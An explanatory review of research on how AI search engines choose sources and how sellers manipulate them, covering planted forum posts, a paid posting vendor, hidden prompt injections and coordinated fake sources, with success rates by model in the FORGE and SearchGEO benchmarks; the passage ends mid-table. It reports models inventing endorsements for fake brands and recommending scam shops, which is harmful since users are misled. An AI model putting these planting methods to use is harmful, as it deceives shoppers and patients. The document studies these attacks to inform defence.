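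The difficulty with such data is that popular websites get more citations for many reasons. If popular sites also happen to use FAQ blocks, then FAQ blocks will look effective. Chen and Koudas dealt with this by comparing each page only with other pages on the same website:

$$y_{pw} = \alpha_w + \mathbf{x}_{pw}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta} + \varepsilon_{pw}$$

In this model, *y* is log<sub>2</sub>(1 + citations) for page *p* on website *w*. The term *α<sub>w</sub>* accounts for whatever makes the whole website popular, **x** contains the page's features, **β** contains their effects, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. A coefficient of 0.19 means roughly 14% more citations, because 2<sup>0.19</sup> is about 1.14.

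The correction changes the picture for the edits that the industry most often recommends:

| Feature of the page | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema.org markup (labels in the code for machines) | +7.5% | −5.3% |

All four differences between websites are statistically significant, but none of the differences between pages on the same website are. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter.

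Differences between websites matter when interpreting much of the industry's own research. *Citation Worthiness* (Beus and Weissbach, 2026), a study by the SEO software company SISTRIX of 96,418 cited pages, lists FAQ markup and author boxes among the practices that work. To determine whether an author box led to a citation, researchers have to hold the website constant, because the site might have been cited without it.

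Chen and Koudas tested fourteen features, so a few were likely to look important by luck. They counted an effect as real only if it passed five tests:

1. It remained significant after a correction for testing fourteen features at once.
2. A method that drops weak predictors kept it in at least 60% of 200 random resamples of the data.
3. It held up when a more flexible model adjusted for all the other features.
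4. Its effect ran steadily in one direction or turned only once.
5. It had the same sign in at least four of five versions of the data, such as only the early days or only the late ones.

Two features passed all five: how closely the page's title matched any of the questions in meaning, and how closely its best-matching paragraph did. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much pages differ) in the title's match was associated with 14.1% more citations, and the same increase in the paragraph's match with 15.5% more.

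The results were less encouraging for sellers' own pages. On the internet providers' sites, neither feature passed all five tests, possibly because those companies build their pages from templates and the pages don't differ much. Among the small software vendors, a better title match was associated with 33.6% more citations for the companies' own pages. None of these results establishes causation, because pages with well-matched titles may also be better in other ways.

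They are also small compared with everything else that affects citation. Within a website, all fourteen features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited a page. The way ChatGPT's own search retrieved the page explained 32%.

### Retrieved but not cited

Chen and Koudas got the second figure by sending the same questions to ChatGPT's API again and recording which pages the search returned. On average, the search returned 26 pages and the answer cited three. All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited came from its search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of those results but only 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20.

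That seems to support Puerto and colleagues' case for traditional SEO, but 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the queries ChatGPT had written. Google's results often included different pages from the same websites. SEO may help these engines find a site, but a high rank on Google doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will retrieve a particular page.

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the ordinary ChatGPT website, where the researchers could see the searches behind each answer. They put 80 questions to GPT-5.5 Instant, 20 times each. A typical run retrieved about 23 main candidates and cited 6.5 pages. The citation count is on the high side because it includes supporting pages attached to a reference, which the user may not see separately.

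Retrieving more pages did not lead to many more citations. For each answer, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the team tested on fewer questions, ran about 12 searches and found 74 main candidates but cited only 7.8 pages. Longer searches give a seller's page more chances to be retrieved, but also more rivals for nearly the same number of citations.

The candidates also varied widely from run to run. With GPT-5.5 Instant, about 45% of the pages retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and fewer than 8% appeared in at least 14. A company that asks ChatGPT a question once before a rewrite and once after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the rewrite. For questions in Chinese, about 70% of runs used only English searches.

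Chen and Koudas's exact percentages may not apply to the ChatGPT that most people use. They tested small, cheap models, and Jiang and colleagues found that the API retrieved less than a quarter of the pages that the ChatGPT website cited.

*AI-Cited Pages More Often Got Straight To The Answer* (Southern, 2026) reports that cited pages answered a question in their first lines more often than other pages did. The difference was smaller when the comparison was with pages that the AI had retrieved but not cited. A direct opening may therefore help partly by getting the page retrieved.

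### Manipulations that fail before the answer

Retrieval is also an obstacle for sellers who use prompt injection. Earlier papers reported that the strongest such methods could put a product at the top of an AI's recommendations about 80% of the time, but those tests gave the altered text straight to the model that writes the answer. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the altered listings back into a catalog of Amazon products and ran the whole process of retrieval, reranking and answering.

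They tested seven methods. In the main test, each altered a listing that normally came tenth after reranking, while only the top five reached the answering model. Without help, the product had no chance of a recommendation. The team counted a success when it appeared among the three that the model recommended. These are averages over two retrieval systems:

| Type of manipulation | Listing still retrieved | Success with retrieval assumed | Success through the whole process |
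|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed command added to the listing (one method) | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Text that an AI writes and refines by trial and error (three methods) | 92% | 54% | 47% |
| Strings computed from the model's internals (three methods) | 75% | 2% | 1% |

Overall, the search step failed to retrieve about a fifth of the altered listings. It missed listings with the fixed command most often, because the added text made them a worse match for the query. The computed strings barely worked even when the researchers guaranteed retrieval, so the search step was not the main reason they failed.

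The table's worrying results are for AI-written text. Four of the seven methods rarely reached the recommendations, but the three that used AI-written text still succeeded about half the time. Their text stayed close to the subject of the query, so the search system kept finding it. One of the three did slightly better in the full process than when retrieval was assumed.

Real shopping systems may be harder to manipulate than the one Yin and colleagues tested. They used one small model, Qwen3-8B, for both reranking and answering, and chose it partly because it is known to be vulnerable. They also gave it only titles and descriptions, without the ratings and sales records a shop would have.

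### Why laboratory gains shrink

Holding the retrieved pages fixed has become the standard way to compare GEO methods, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). This isolates the effect of the rewrite but ignores whether the engine retrieves the page at all, which often determines whether the page is cited. If an engine retrieves a page for one query in ten, raising the page's citation rate after retrieval from 57% to 80% adds only about two citations per 100 queries.

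Tests that skip retrieval can also miss a benefit. Tian and colleagues ran a separate test in which each page had to rank in the top ten against 50 competitors. Their repairs raised the share of queries that retrieved the page from 51.7% to 67.4%, but raised a retrieved page's chance of being cited only from 85.2% to 89.4%. The overall citation rate rose from 43.6% to 59.8%, mostly because pages were retrieved more often. However, their search system matched words, while ChatGPT's seems to rely more on meaning.

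Their test on ChatGPT itself gave a smaller gain, from 39% to 48% over 160 queries. The researchers told ChatGPT to open the edited pages, so the pages did not have to appear in its search results first. A real seller's gain could therefore be even smaller.

Results also depend on the model. Tian and colleagues' repairs added about 23 percentage points with GPT-4.1-mini but fewer than eight with the larger GPT-4.1, which already cited 77% of the unedited pages. The effect of source order, which was large in C-SEO Bench, varies by model too. Chen and Koudas showed models the same sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's cited it about equally often in every position. *AI Citation Test Finds Source Order Matters Less Than It Looks* (Southern, 2026) describes another controlled test in which order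 had less influence than the raw data suggested.

Engines change even within a few months. In Chen and Koudas's data, the pages ChatGPT favored in one two-week period did little to predict which pages it favored ten weeks later. The two periods shared only 14% of the variation within websites. A rewrite that matched the engine's searches in June may no longer have matched them in September.

The effect of a rewrite also depends on the competing pages. In the 2023 experiment, a rewritten page competed with four unedited pages, whereas a page that ChatGPT retrieves today competes with about 20, some from websites the model already recognizes. Chen and Koudas found that such websites had 1.6 times the odds of being cited as other websites at the same search rank. Some competing pages will have been rewritten in the same way, and Puerto and colleagues found that the average gain shrinks as more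 sellers adopt a method.

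## Planting posts on sites that AI agents already read

If AI agents rarely retrieve a seller's own pages, the seller can post on other sites that the agents read often. These include some forums, video sites and blogging services, where almost anyone can publish. The seller needs an account on the site but no access to the model or the search engine.

The fake Apollo-9 wristband showed that planted content can work, and two research teams have since tried to measure how often it does. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University, posted invented claims on live websites and checked whether ten AI-search platforms cited them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, simulated comments on existing pages instead of posting them.

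### Who gets cited and who may post

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked each platform the same 120 questions, roughly half in Chinese and half in English. The questions covered products, technical facts, news and opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. Grok supplied more than a third of the citations, so the combined totals are skewed toward the sources it cites.

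A few sites got a large share of the citations, but the share varied by platform. Wenxin, the assistant from the Chinese search company Baidu, gave 70.8% of its citations to its top 20 sites, while DeepSeek gave its top 20 only 20.5%. A fifth of Wenxin's citations went to Baijiahao, a publishing service that Baidu also owns. Doubao cited sites owned by its parent company, ByteDance, 13.5 times as often as other platforms did. ChatGPT's most-cited site was Wikipedia, with only 3.2% of its citations.

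No single site would reach every platform. On average, two platforms had only about six or seven of their top 20 sites in common.

Ordinary users could post on about eight of a typical platform's ten most-cited sites. That doesn't mean ordinary users wrote most of the cited pages, since a citation to YouTube may lead to a broadcaster's official video. To find out how easy posting was, the team tried to open three accounts on each of 22 sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen sites had low or moderate barriers to both steps, and most posts appeared within minutes. Some heavily cited sites were much harder to use:

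| Site | Citations | What a new account faced |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 572 | Easy sign-up, but users need points from other users' votes, and moderators delete strictly |
| YouTube | 497 | No limit on videos, but text posts need 500 subscribers |
| Baijiahao | 290 | A phone number, then up to 15 posts a day |
| SMZDM (Chinese shopping advice) | 268 | A phone number, with some risk that the site quietly hides posts |
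| NetEase | 250 | A real-name identity check, a week's wait and strict deletion |

AI companies decide which sites to cite, but site owners decide who may post there. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch a citation–governance gap. A moderator who leaves up a post about a keyboard has checked it against the forum's rules but probably hasn't considered whether ChatGPT should use it as evidence. Harold Triedman of the Cornell team makes a similar point in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*: "LLMs export their trust to external content moderation strategies."

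### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

In April, the Fudan team posted an article on each of three subjects to nine sites, for 27 articles in all. The team invented two of the subjects, an ergonomic keyboard and the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a method for managing fuel tanks in low gravity. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the team added an invented report.

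Each article contained made-up names and figures, which the researchers call markers. Before posting, they checked that the markers did not appear in AI answers or web search results. Any marker that an AI answer later repeated must have come from their posts.

Within seven days, eight of the ten platforms had cited an article about the protocol. Qwen and DeepSeek had not. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, points out that four of the eight were English-web tools and that the other topics mostly didn't land:

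| Subject | Platforms citing it | Answers citing it after the first citation | Answers repeating a marker after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Programmer debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table overstate how well the method worked, because they leave out every answer a platform gave before it first cited the posts. Of all 1,004 answers collected that week, 17.5% cited one of the posts and 7.5% repeated a marker.

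A citation also didn't guarantee that the answer used the planted claims. Once Perplexity had found the protocol, it cited the posts in 37% of its answers but never repeated a marker. Doubao repeated one in 66%. (Whether an agent goes on to recommend a planted product is a further question.)

The keyboard and the protocol were both fictitious, but the keyboard did much worse. This may be because it had to compete with many real keyboards, while nobody else had written about the protocol. But the researchers can't be sure, because the platforms also had to answer different kinds of questions about the two.

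Doubao cited the protocol on the first day, while ChatGPT took several days. The team deleted all the articles after day 11, and Doubao was still citing them when the test ended on day 15. An AI may therefore keep citing a planted post for a while after a moderator removes it.

### Ten more inventions

Because one success with an odd engineering concept could have been luck, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more inventions, including a toy, a television show, a bookstore and a midnight soymilk stall. They published one post about each invention on each of three sites and asked all ten platforms about the inventions every day for a week.

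An average of 4.9 platforms cited each invention, compared with eight for the protocol, and the results varied widely. Eight platforms and 58.1% of answers cited a photography project, compared with four platforms and 22.9% of answers for the toy. No platform cited a scented storage box, apparently because they mistook its name for something else. DeepSeek cited none of the ten inventions.

Overall, 32.4% of the 2,100 answers cited a planted post. This figure is not directly comparable with the protocol's 62.9% because it includes answers from before the first citation. If a third of the 1,004 answers in the first test were about the protocol, roughly 39% of those answers cited it. On that assumption, the citation rate fell only modestly, even though each subject had three posts instead of nine. The share of answers that repeated a marker rose from about 20% to 28.8%, but the number of platforms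 reached clearly fell.

Nine of the ten inventions got at least one citation. This is little evidence of how a real product would do, because all ten were fictitious and had almost no competition. Liu and colleagues say they have not shown reliable manipulation of arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. Competitive commercial subjects may need more posts, older accounts or more engagement from other users. The team also wrote its own questions, since records of what people ask are private. It expects the exact percentages to change as platforms update, and considers the concentration of citations and the ease of posting the more lasting findings.

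### The right site beats more posts

To compare sites directly, the Fudan team also wrote five matched pairs of articles about little-visited travel destinations. It put one article from each pair on a site that AI platforms often cite and the other on a site that they rarely or never cite. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site showed up first in AI answers. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any platform cited one. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations within a week.

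Germain's hot-dog article is a counterexample. AI systems repeated its claims even though it was on a personal site that, according to Search Engine Journal, generally received very little search traffic. The article's narrow subject probably helped, and his site may also have been better established in search engines than the team's blog.

Posting more articles on a good site brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. The team published between one and 20 articles about each of six invented devices on Sohu, a Chinese portal. The device with one article got 24 citations and the device with 20 got 128, so 20 times as many articles earned roughly five times as many citations. The devices themselves may account for some of that difference, because the team tested each number of articles on a different device. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of these articles.

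### Thirteen posts for $14

Liu and colleagues then paid a Chinese GEO vendor to post for them. They made up a scientific imaging technique and posed as researchers who wanted more visibility for a publication. The vendor asked which AI platforms they wanted to target, and they chose the cheapest option, which was $14 for one platform.

The vendor published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated the invented details.

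The vendor used existing accounts that had posted about unrelated businesses, so it could avoid some of the barriers the team had met with new accounts. Toutiao, for example, requires an account to have at least 1,000 followers before it can publish, and the vendor put four posts there. These barriers may therefore do little to stop a professional.

This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, and the researchers confirmed a citation on only one platform. It shows that such a service exists and can work, but not how often customers get what they pay for.

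### Why more searches don't bring more independent sources

A deep-research agent breaks a question into smaller ones, runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Zhang and colleagues found that the same pages kept coming up, so a single comment planted on one of them may not get lost among the many sources.

They tested three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions about 11 topics, such as canceling Comcast's Xfinity internet service or finding brunch in Detroit. They chose topics where people often rely on community advice and where someone could gain from manipulation, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

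A page's recurrence is the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieves it:

$$\text{recurrence}(u) = \frac{|\{q \in C : u \in R(q)\}|}{|C|}$$

Here *C* is the set of questions on one topic, and *R*(*q*) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question *q*. The numerator is the number of questions for which the agent retrieved page *u*. The highest value was 48%, for a page that STORM retrieved for 16 of the 33 Comcast questions. 404 Media reports that agents cite user-written content in roughly half of all queries, apparently misreading this figure. In all three systems, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came back for two or more questions.

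This happens because an agent's smaller questions are mostly similar to the original, and they all go to the same search engine, which tends to rank the same pages highly. A Reddit thread about canceling Xfinity that matches one wording probably matches several others.

An agent that searches more widely can even help the seller. STORM retrieved about 28 different pages per question, compared with about six for OmniThink, but it also had four times as many recurring user-written pages. Each extra search is another chance to retrieve the planted comment, and retrieving it once may be enough. In Co-STORM, a planted claim cited in one round of research stays in the notes the agent uses to write its final report.

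Fewer pages may recur in commercial products, since the pages ChatGPT retrieves vary widely even for the same question. A seller would have to find the few that do recur, which anyone can try to do by asking the question repeatedly.

### From search result to report

Zhang and colleagues tested planted text without publishing any by intercepting the agents' search results. For each topic, they chose the user-written page that had appeared most often in the results. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to its snippet (the short extract shown in search results) that praised an invented product or service.

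They separately counted how often a search returned the altered snippet (exposure), the agent cited the altered page (citation), and the report named the invented product (mention).

| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention, if exposed | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

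The study's headline result, a mention rate of 38% to 51%, holds only when the search returns the altered snippet. No report named the invented product otherwise, so the overall rate is the product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure})$$

Co-STORM's overall rate was 0.606 × 0.506, or about 30.7%. STORM was slightly less likely than Co-STORM to repeat the planted words after reading them, but it read them more often and had the highest overall rate.

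Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall rates to between 33% and 46%. The team also added a longer text, about 130 words, to the end of complete Reddit threads, where it made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. With three threads altered per topic, the agents still mentioned the product in 30% to 53% of the runs that returned an altered thread.

Whenever STORM read the planted text about an alternative to the roadside-assistance club AAA, it named the invented service, but it never named the invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that language models discount claims about an unknown coin more than claims about an unknown towing service.

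All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and stronger models may be harder to fool. The researchers couldn't run the test on commercial agents without putting false claims on the live web, but they did compare how often those agents cited user-written sites. Such sites received 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, while OpenAI's deep research agent cited them only three times in 176 reports. OpenAI's agent may have read more of these sites than it cited.

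### A supplements forum becomes a target

Companies were meanwhile trying something similar on the real Reddit. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, were banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides here are mostly injectable compounds, and some are lightly regulated. The moderators said companies selling these treatments were using the forum for answer engine optimization (AEO), another name for GEO. According to TechSpot, users would be able to discuss the two subjects only in weekly threads.

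The posts were hard to recognize as advertising. A moderator described vague, provocative questions that draw many replies, such as whether the hype around vitamin D is justified. Brand names then appear in the discussion as if by chance. The accounts often have ordinary-looking histories, and some belong to real people whom companies pay to take part.

In one thread, an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After others commented, the user added a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking for it. The moderators, who believe the app's creators wrote the post, deleted the thread.

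However, they saw only the posts, not the AI answers the posts were meant to change. After learning of the moderation changes, Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on those answers. They collected 460 questions from Reddit forums about supplements and planted a short comment recommending a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM's searches returned the comment for 21.5% of the questions, and its reports named the compound for 10%. The 10% rate is much lower than in the main test, partly because the questions were more varied, but it is still worrying in health advice.

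Reddit says it has spent 20 years detecting fake accounts and coordinated manipulation. A fake 13-word recommendation is hard for moderators to identify, because genuine users also recommend things in one sentence. One r/biohackers moderator worried about punishing people who had done nothing wrong. An AI company could ignore all user posts, but it would also lose the honest advice in them.

The simulation also assumed that the planted comment would stay up. Neither team measured how long such a comment would last on Reddit, where the Fudan researchers found that deletion is strict, so the real rate could be well below 10%.

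## When an agent repeats planted claims as its own advice

In June 2026, two research teams published benchmarks, FORGE and SearchGEO, that test whether an agent presents planted claims as its own recommendations. This failure is more serious than naming an invented product without telling the user to buy it. Both teams found it in nearly every model they tested, but the safest of the twelve models in FORGE was the least safe of the thirteen in SearchGEO.

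### From retrieval to endorsement

An agent may retrieve a planted page without using it. Kriplani (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, added one neutral mention of an invented brand to ordinary web articles. In the most favorable condition, the altered passage was among the top ten search results for 82% of queries, but only 63% of the answers named the brand.

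An agent may also cite a page without adopting its claims, as Perplexity did with the posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. Similarly, a chatbot may show a risky shop without recommending it. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about shopping for roughly 151 brands. Of the answers that showed risky shops, such as sites that impersonated a real retailer, 57% recommended the shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper.

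Prompt injection works only if the agent obeys an injected command. The SearchGEO paper, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), describes a test page that looks like a neutral guide to diabetes supplements but contains a hidden instruction to list an invented brand.

Planted text can get an agent to endorse a product without instructing it to. In another version of the page, the hidden text describes a large study in which the same brand came out best. An agent that ignores every order it finds on the web could still recommend the supplement because it treats the study as evidence.

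### Fake brands in real search results

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, built FORGE from real web pages. They chose 225 products and services in 15 categories, from screen protectors to bakeries, ran a Chinese-language web search for each, and saved the first ten usable pages. They replaced the most prominent brand in each of the top three pages with an invented one, leaving the rest of the text, the web address and the rank unchanged. Twelve models then read the ten pages and recommended five options.

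The fooled rate is the share of answers that name the fake brand. An answer could also name the brand to warn against it, so Luo and Chen checked all 1,154 answers that named one. In 99% of them, the fake brand was in the numbered list of recommendations. Only ten had a warning phrase near the name, and none of the eight they inspected was a warning. When models read the original pages instead, none of 275 answers named a fake brand.

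Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest fooled rate, 13.3%, and Ministral-3R, a small model with downloadable weights, had the highest, 73.8%. Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 40.4%, about three times that of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both close to 50%. When a model recommended the fake brand, it ranked that brand first 57% of the time.

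The category affected the fooled rate about as much as the model did. The average rate was 22.8% for phones and computers and 81.7% for dining. GPT-5.4 recommended the fake brand for one of the 15 phone and computer products and for 14 of the 15 kinds of restaurant.

Luo and Chen think models resist when they already know the real brands. To test this, they asked six models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and measured how much the lists of each pair of models overlapped:

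$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of brands that the two models named. If each names five phone brands and they have three in common, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Categories with more overlap tended to have lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories.

Some of this may come from the market rather than the models. A few companies dominate phones, while a city has thousands of restaurants, so models have less to agree on when recommending restaurants. Luo and Chen compared the two explanations in four models, and the number of different brands in the retrieved pages predicted the fooled rate slightly better than the models' agreement did. Either way, the models did worst where no brand is an obvious choice, which is also where people are most likely to want advice.

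### One page or several

A single altered page sometimes fooled a model, but mostly when it came first. In a smaller test on six open models, one altered page in first place fooled them 2% to 27% of the time. When the same page was anywhere from second to tenth, the rate averaged 1% to 4%. This test covered phones, appliances and electronics, where models are hardest to fool, so one page about restaurants might well fool them more often.

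Sellers can often reach that first place, because in 52% of the searches the top page was on a forum, blog service or similar site where anyone with an account can post.

The six models' fooled rates were higher when more pages were altered. They ranged from 16% to 64% with three altered pages and from 44% to 100% with all ten.

The kind of alteration also made a large difference. On a subset of 75 products, swapping the brand in three pages fooled the twelve models 38% of the time on average. Adding a promotional paragraph fooled them 25% of the time, possibly because the real brands were still on the page. Replacing the whole page with an AI-written review raised the rate to 78%. The main results may therefore understate what a seller could achieve by writing new pages, if those pages rank as well as the ones they replaced.

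### Support that no seller wrote

For screen protectors, the fake brand was Langyu. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second and told the user that technical communities similar to V2EX, a Chinese forum, frequently recommend it and that it had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked Langyu first and called it "the price-performance and reputation king."

The models made up these claims themselves, as the three altered pages only added the new name to otherwise real text. Across the benchmark, answers that recommended a fake brand used phrases of this kind 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers that didn't. Such an answer gives users a stronger sales pitch than the planted pages did, and they can't find the source of the added claims by opening those pages.

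Having a model write out its reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent this. Luo and Chen tested two small open models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the fooled rate rose from 38.7% to 56.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 71.6% to 80.4% for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The size of the effect is uncertain because the main experiment used the same products but found lower rates (45.8% and 73.3%) than this one did with reasoning on.

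Longer reasoning may help a model reject planted claims. One of the open models typically wrote about 8,000 characters of reasoning when it detected and rejected the fake brand, compared with about 1,400 when it recommended the brand. With short reasoning, a model might settle on the planted name without reasoning long enough to detect the fake. But rejecting a brand may also take more words than accepting it.

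### Six ways to plant a claim

SearchGEO uses 44 English requests for advice, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer IT. Chen and colleagues gave each of 13 models a search tool and let the model decide when to stop searching. The first search always returned planted material among genuine Google results. Later searches could return it again if the query was closely related, but otherwise returned only genuine results.

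The team tested five types of manipulation, one of them in two versions. A language model judged whether each answer recommended the seller's product. A recommendation with a general caveat, such as advice to consult a doctor, still counted.

| What the researchers planted | Average success, 13 models | Success with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that gives a command | 0.3% | 2.3% |
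| Hidden text that gives false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search snippet with a claim missing from the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that appears to come from an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently unconnected sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources, with later ones citing earlier ones | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Averaged over the six rows, success ranged from 0.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. These averages understate the risk for the more vulnerable models, since a seller would skip the methods that fail. The best method worked nearly three times out of four against Gemini 3 Flash.

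Some failed attempts still changed the advice. An answer might, for example, discuss the planted supplement favorably without quite recommending it. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer had moved from a correct reference answer toward the seller's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the same model's score with clean results. When three linked sources did not produce a recommendation, 15% of the answers had still shifted by at least 0.3. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight such answers out of 264.

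### Why agreement works better than hidden text

Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognize and refuse commands in web pages. Several sources that make the same claim give the model no command to refuse. The two hidden-text rows fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash read the same hidden parts of the page in both cases, but false evidence succeeded eight times as often as a command.

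Agreement among sources is normally a good reason to believe a claim. Suppose a positive review is twice as likely for a good password manager as for a bad one. Three independent positive reviews then multiply the odds that the product is good by eight (2 × 2 × 2). If one seller wrote all three and would have written them whatever the product was like, they should not change the odds. The agent sees three web addresses and three writing styles in either case, and it may have no easy way to tell the two cases apart.

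To test whether agreement was the cause, the researchers varied the number of sources shown to Gemini 3 Flash. One source from the agreeing set succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. Repeating a single authority page two or three times made almost no difference. So the model responded to the number of apparently different sources, not merely to seeing the claim more often.

The table somewhat overstates the advantage of agreement over hidden text, because the agreement tests altered three pages and the hidden-text tests altered one. But even one openly promotional source did about twice as well as hidden false evidence.

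*EcoGEO* (2026) reports that a coordinated set of supporting pages earned fictional products more recommendations than methods that optimize a single page. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting sources that a seller controls raised an agent's rate of recommending products with known faults by up to 83.2 percentage points.

### Two models trade places

FORGE and SearchGEO have four models in common, and they put them in almost opposite orders:

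| Model | FORGE, fooled rate | SearchGEO, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |

The percentages in FORGE and SearchGEO are not comparable, since half of the SearchGEO average comes from methods that rarely work. The ranking of models should be more stable, but a developer who chose Gemini 3 Flash based on FORGE would have picked the worst model in SearchGEO.

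FORGE's own follow-up tests explain much of the reversal. The main experiment used Chinese pages in which only the brand had changed, whereas SearchGEO used English and newly written promotional material. Luo and Chen tried each of those changes separately, and each one alone put Gemini 3 Flash behind Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| FORGE test | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, brand swapped, 75 products | 19% | 47% |
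| Chinese, whole page AI-written, same products | 56% | 24% |
| Chinese, brand swapped, three categories | 22% | 67% |
| English, brand swapped, three similar categories | 60% | 47% |

The second row suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is good at spotting synthetic articles. Luo and Chen think it probably filters them out by their style. In SearchGEO, it often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. A brand swap leaves few such signs, because the rest of the page is text that someone wrote about a real product.

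The effect of language is harder to explain. In English, Gemini 3 Flash recommended a fake brand for seven of ten smartphone and digital-device queries. In Chinese, it did so for one of 15 phone and computer products. A lack of information about phone brands in English is unlikely to be the reason. The English test had only 30 answers per model, so its 13-point gap could be chance, but a 45-point gap in the other direction clearly disappeared.

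Differences between the tasks may also have played a part. FORGE's models had to name five options from ten fixed pages, and the top three pages had lost their most prominent real brand. A SearchGEO agent could search again, or suggest talking to a lawyer without naming any product. Extra searching probably doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score, though, because only about 36 of its 711 searches went beyond the subjects the planted pages covered.

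Calling a model "robust" therefore means little without a description of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted English promotional pages about health, finance, law and IT, but it recommended a fake option for all 15 kinds of restaurant in FORGE. GPT-5.4-mini looked almost as safe as Claude in SearchGEO's main test, where attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time, but it accepted 17 of 18 fabricated add-ons for AI agents in a separate test. FORGE and SearchGEO also tested defences, whose effects varied by model too.

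Both benchmarks also assume that planted pages have already reached the agent, so real users would get such recommendations less often.

### Whether rank matters

The benchmarks' results also seem to conflict on whether rank matters. In FORGE, a planted page had little effect unless it came first. In SearchGEO, three agreeing sources succeeded in 77% of cases at the top or bottom of the results and 64% in the middle. These differences are small enough to be chance.

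These results are probably compatible. FORGE's test put one altered page against nine that named other brands, so the altered page may have needed the advantage of being listed first. SearchGEO's planted sources supported one another, so their position may have mattered less. SearchGEO could also have missed a moderate effect of position, because it had only about 44 cases for each one.

SearchGEO and FORGE also tested rank on different models. SearchGEO used only Gemini 3 Flash, while FORGE used six open models and no Gemini model. Chen and Koudas had found that Gemini's model cited sources about equally often in every position, while ChatGPT's favored the first. A seller with one page may therefore need different things from a search engine than a seller with three, and what each needs may also depend on which agent reads the results.

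### Tests of newer models

In September 2026, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues) tested ten models, several of them from that summer. The agents searched a collection of about 72,000 real pages and 770 planted ones, and chose which pages to open. The planted pages promoted invented brands at three levels of persuasiveness. The simplest made a bare claim, the next put the claim in an ordinary-looking guide or review, and the last added ratings, certificates and reports.

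These are the shares of answers that recommended a fake brand after the agent had seen it, for six of the ten models:

| Model | Bare claim | Guide or review | Added evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
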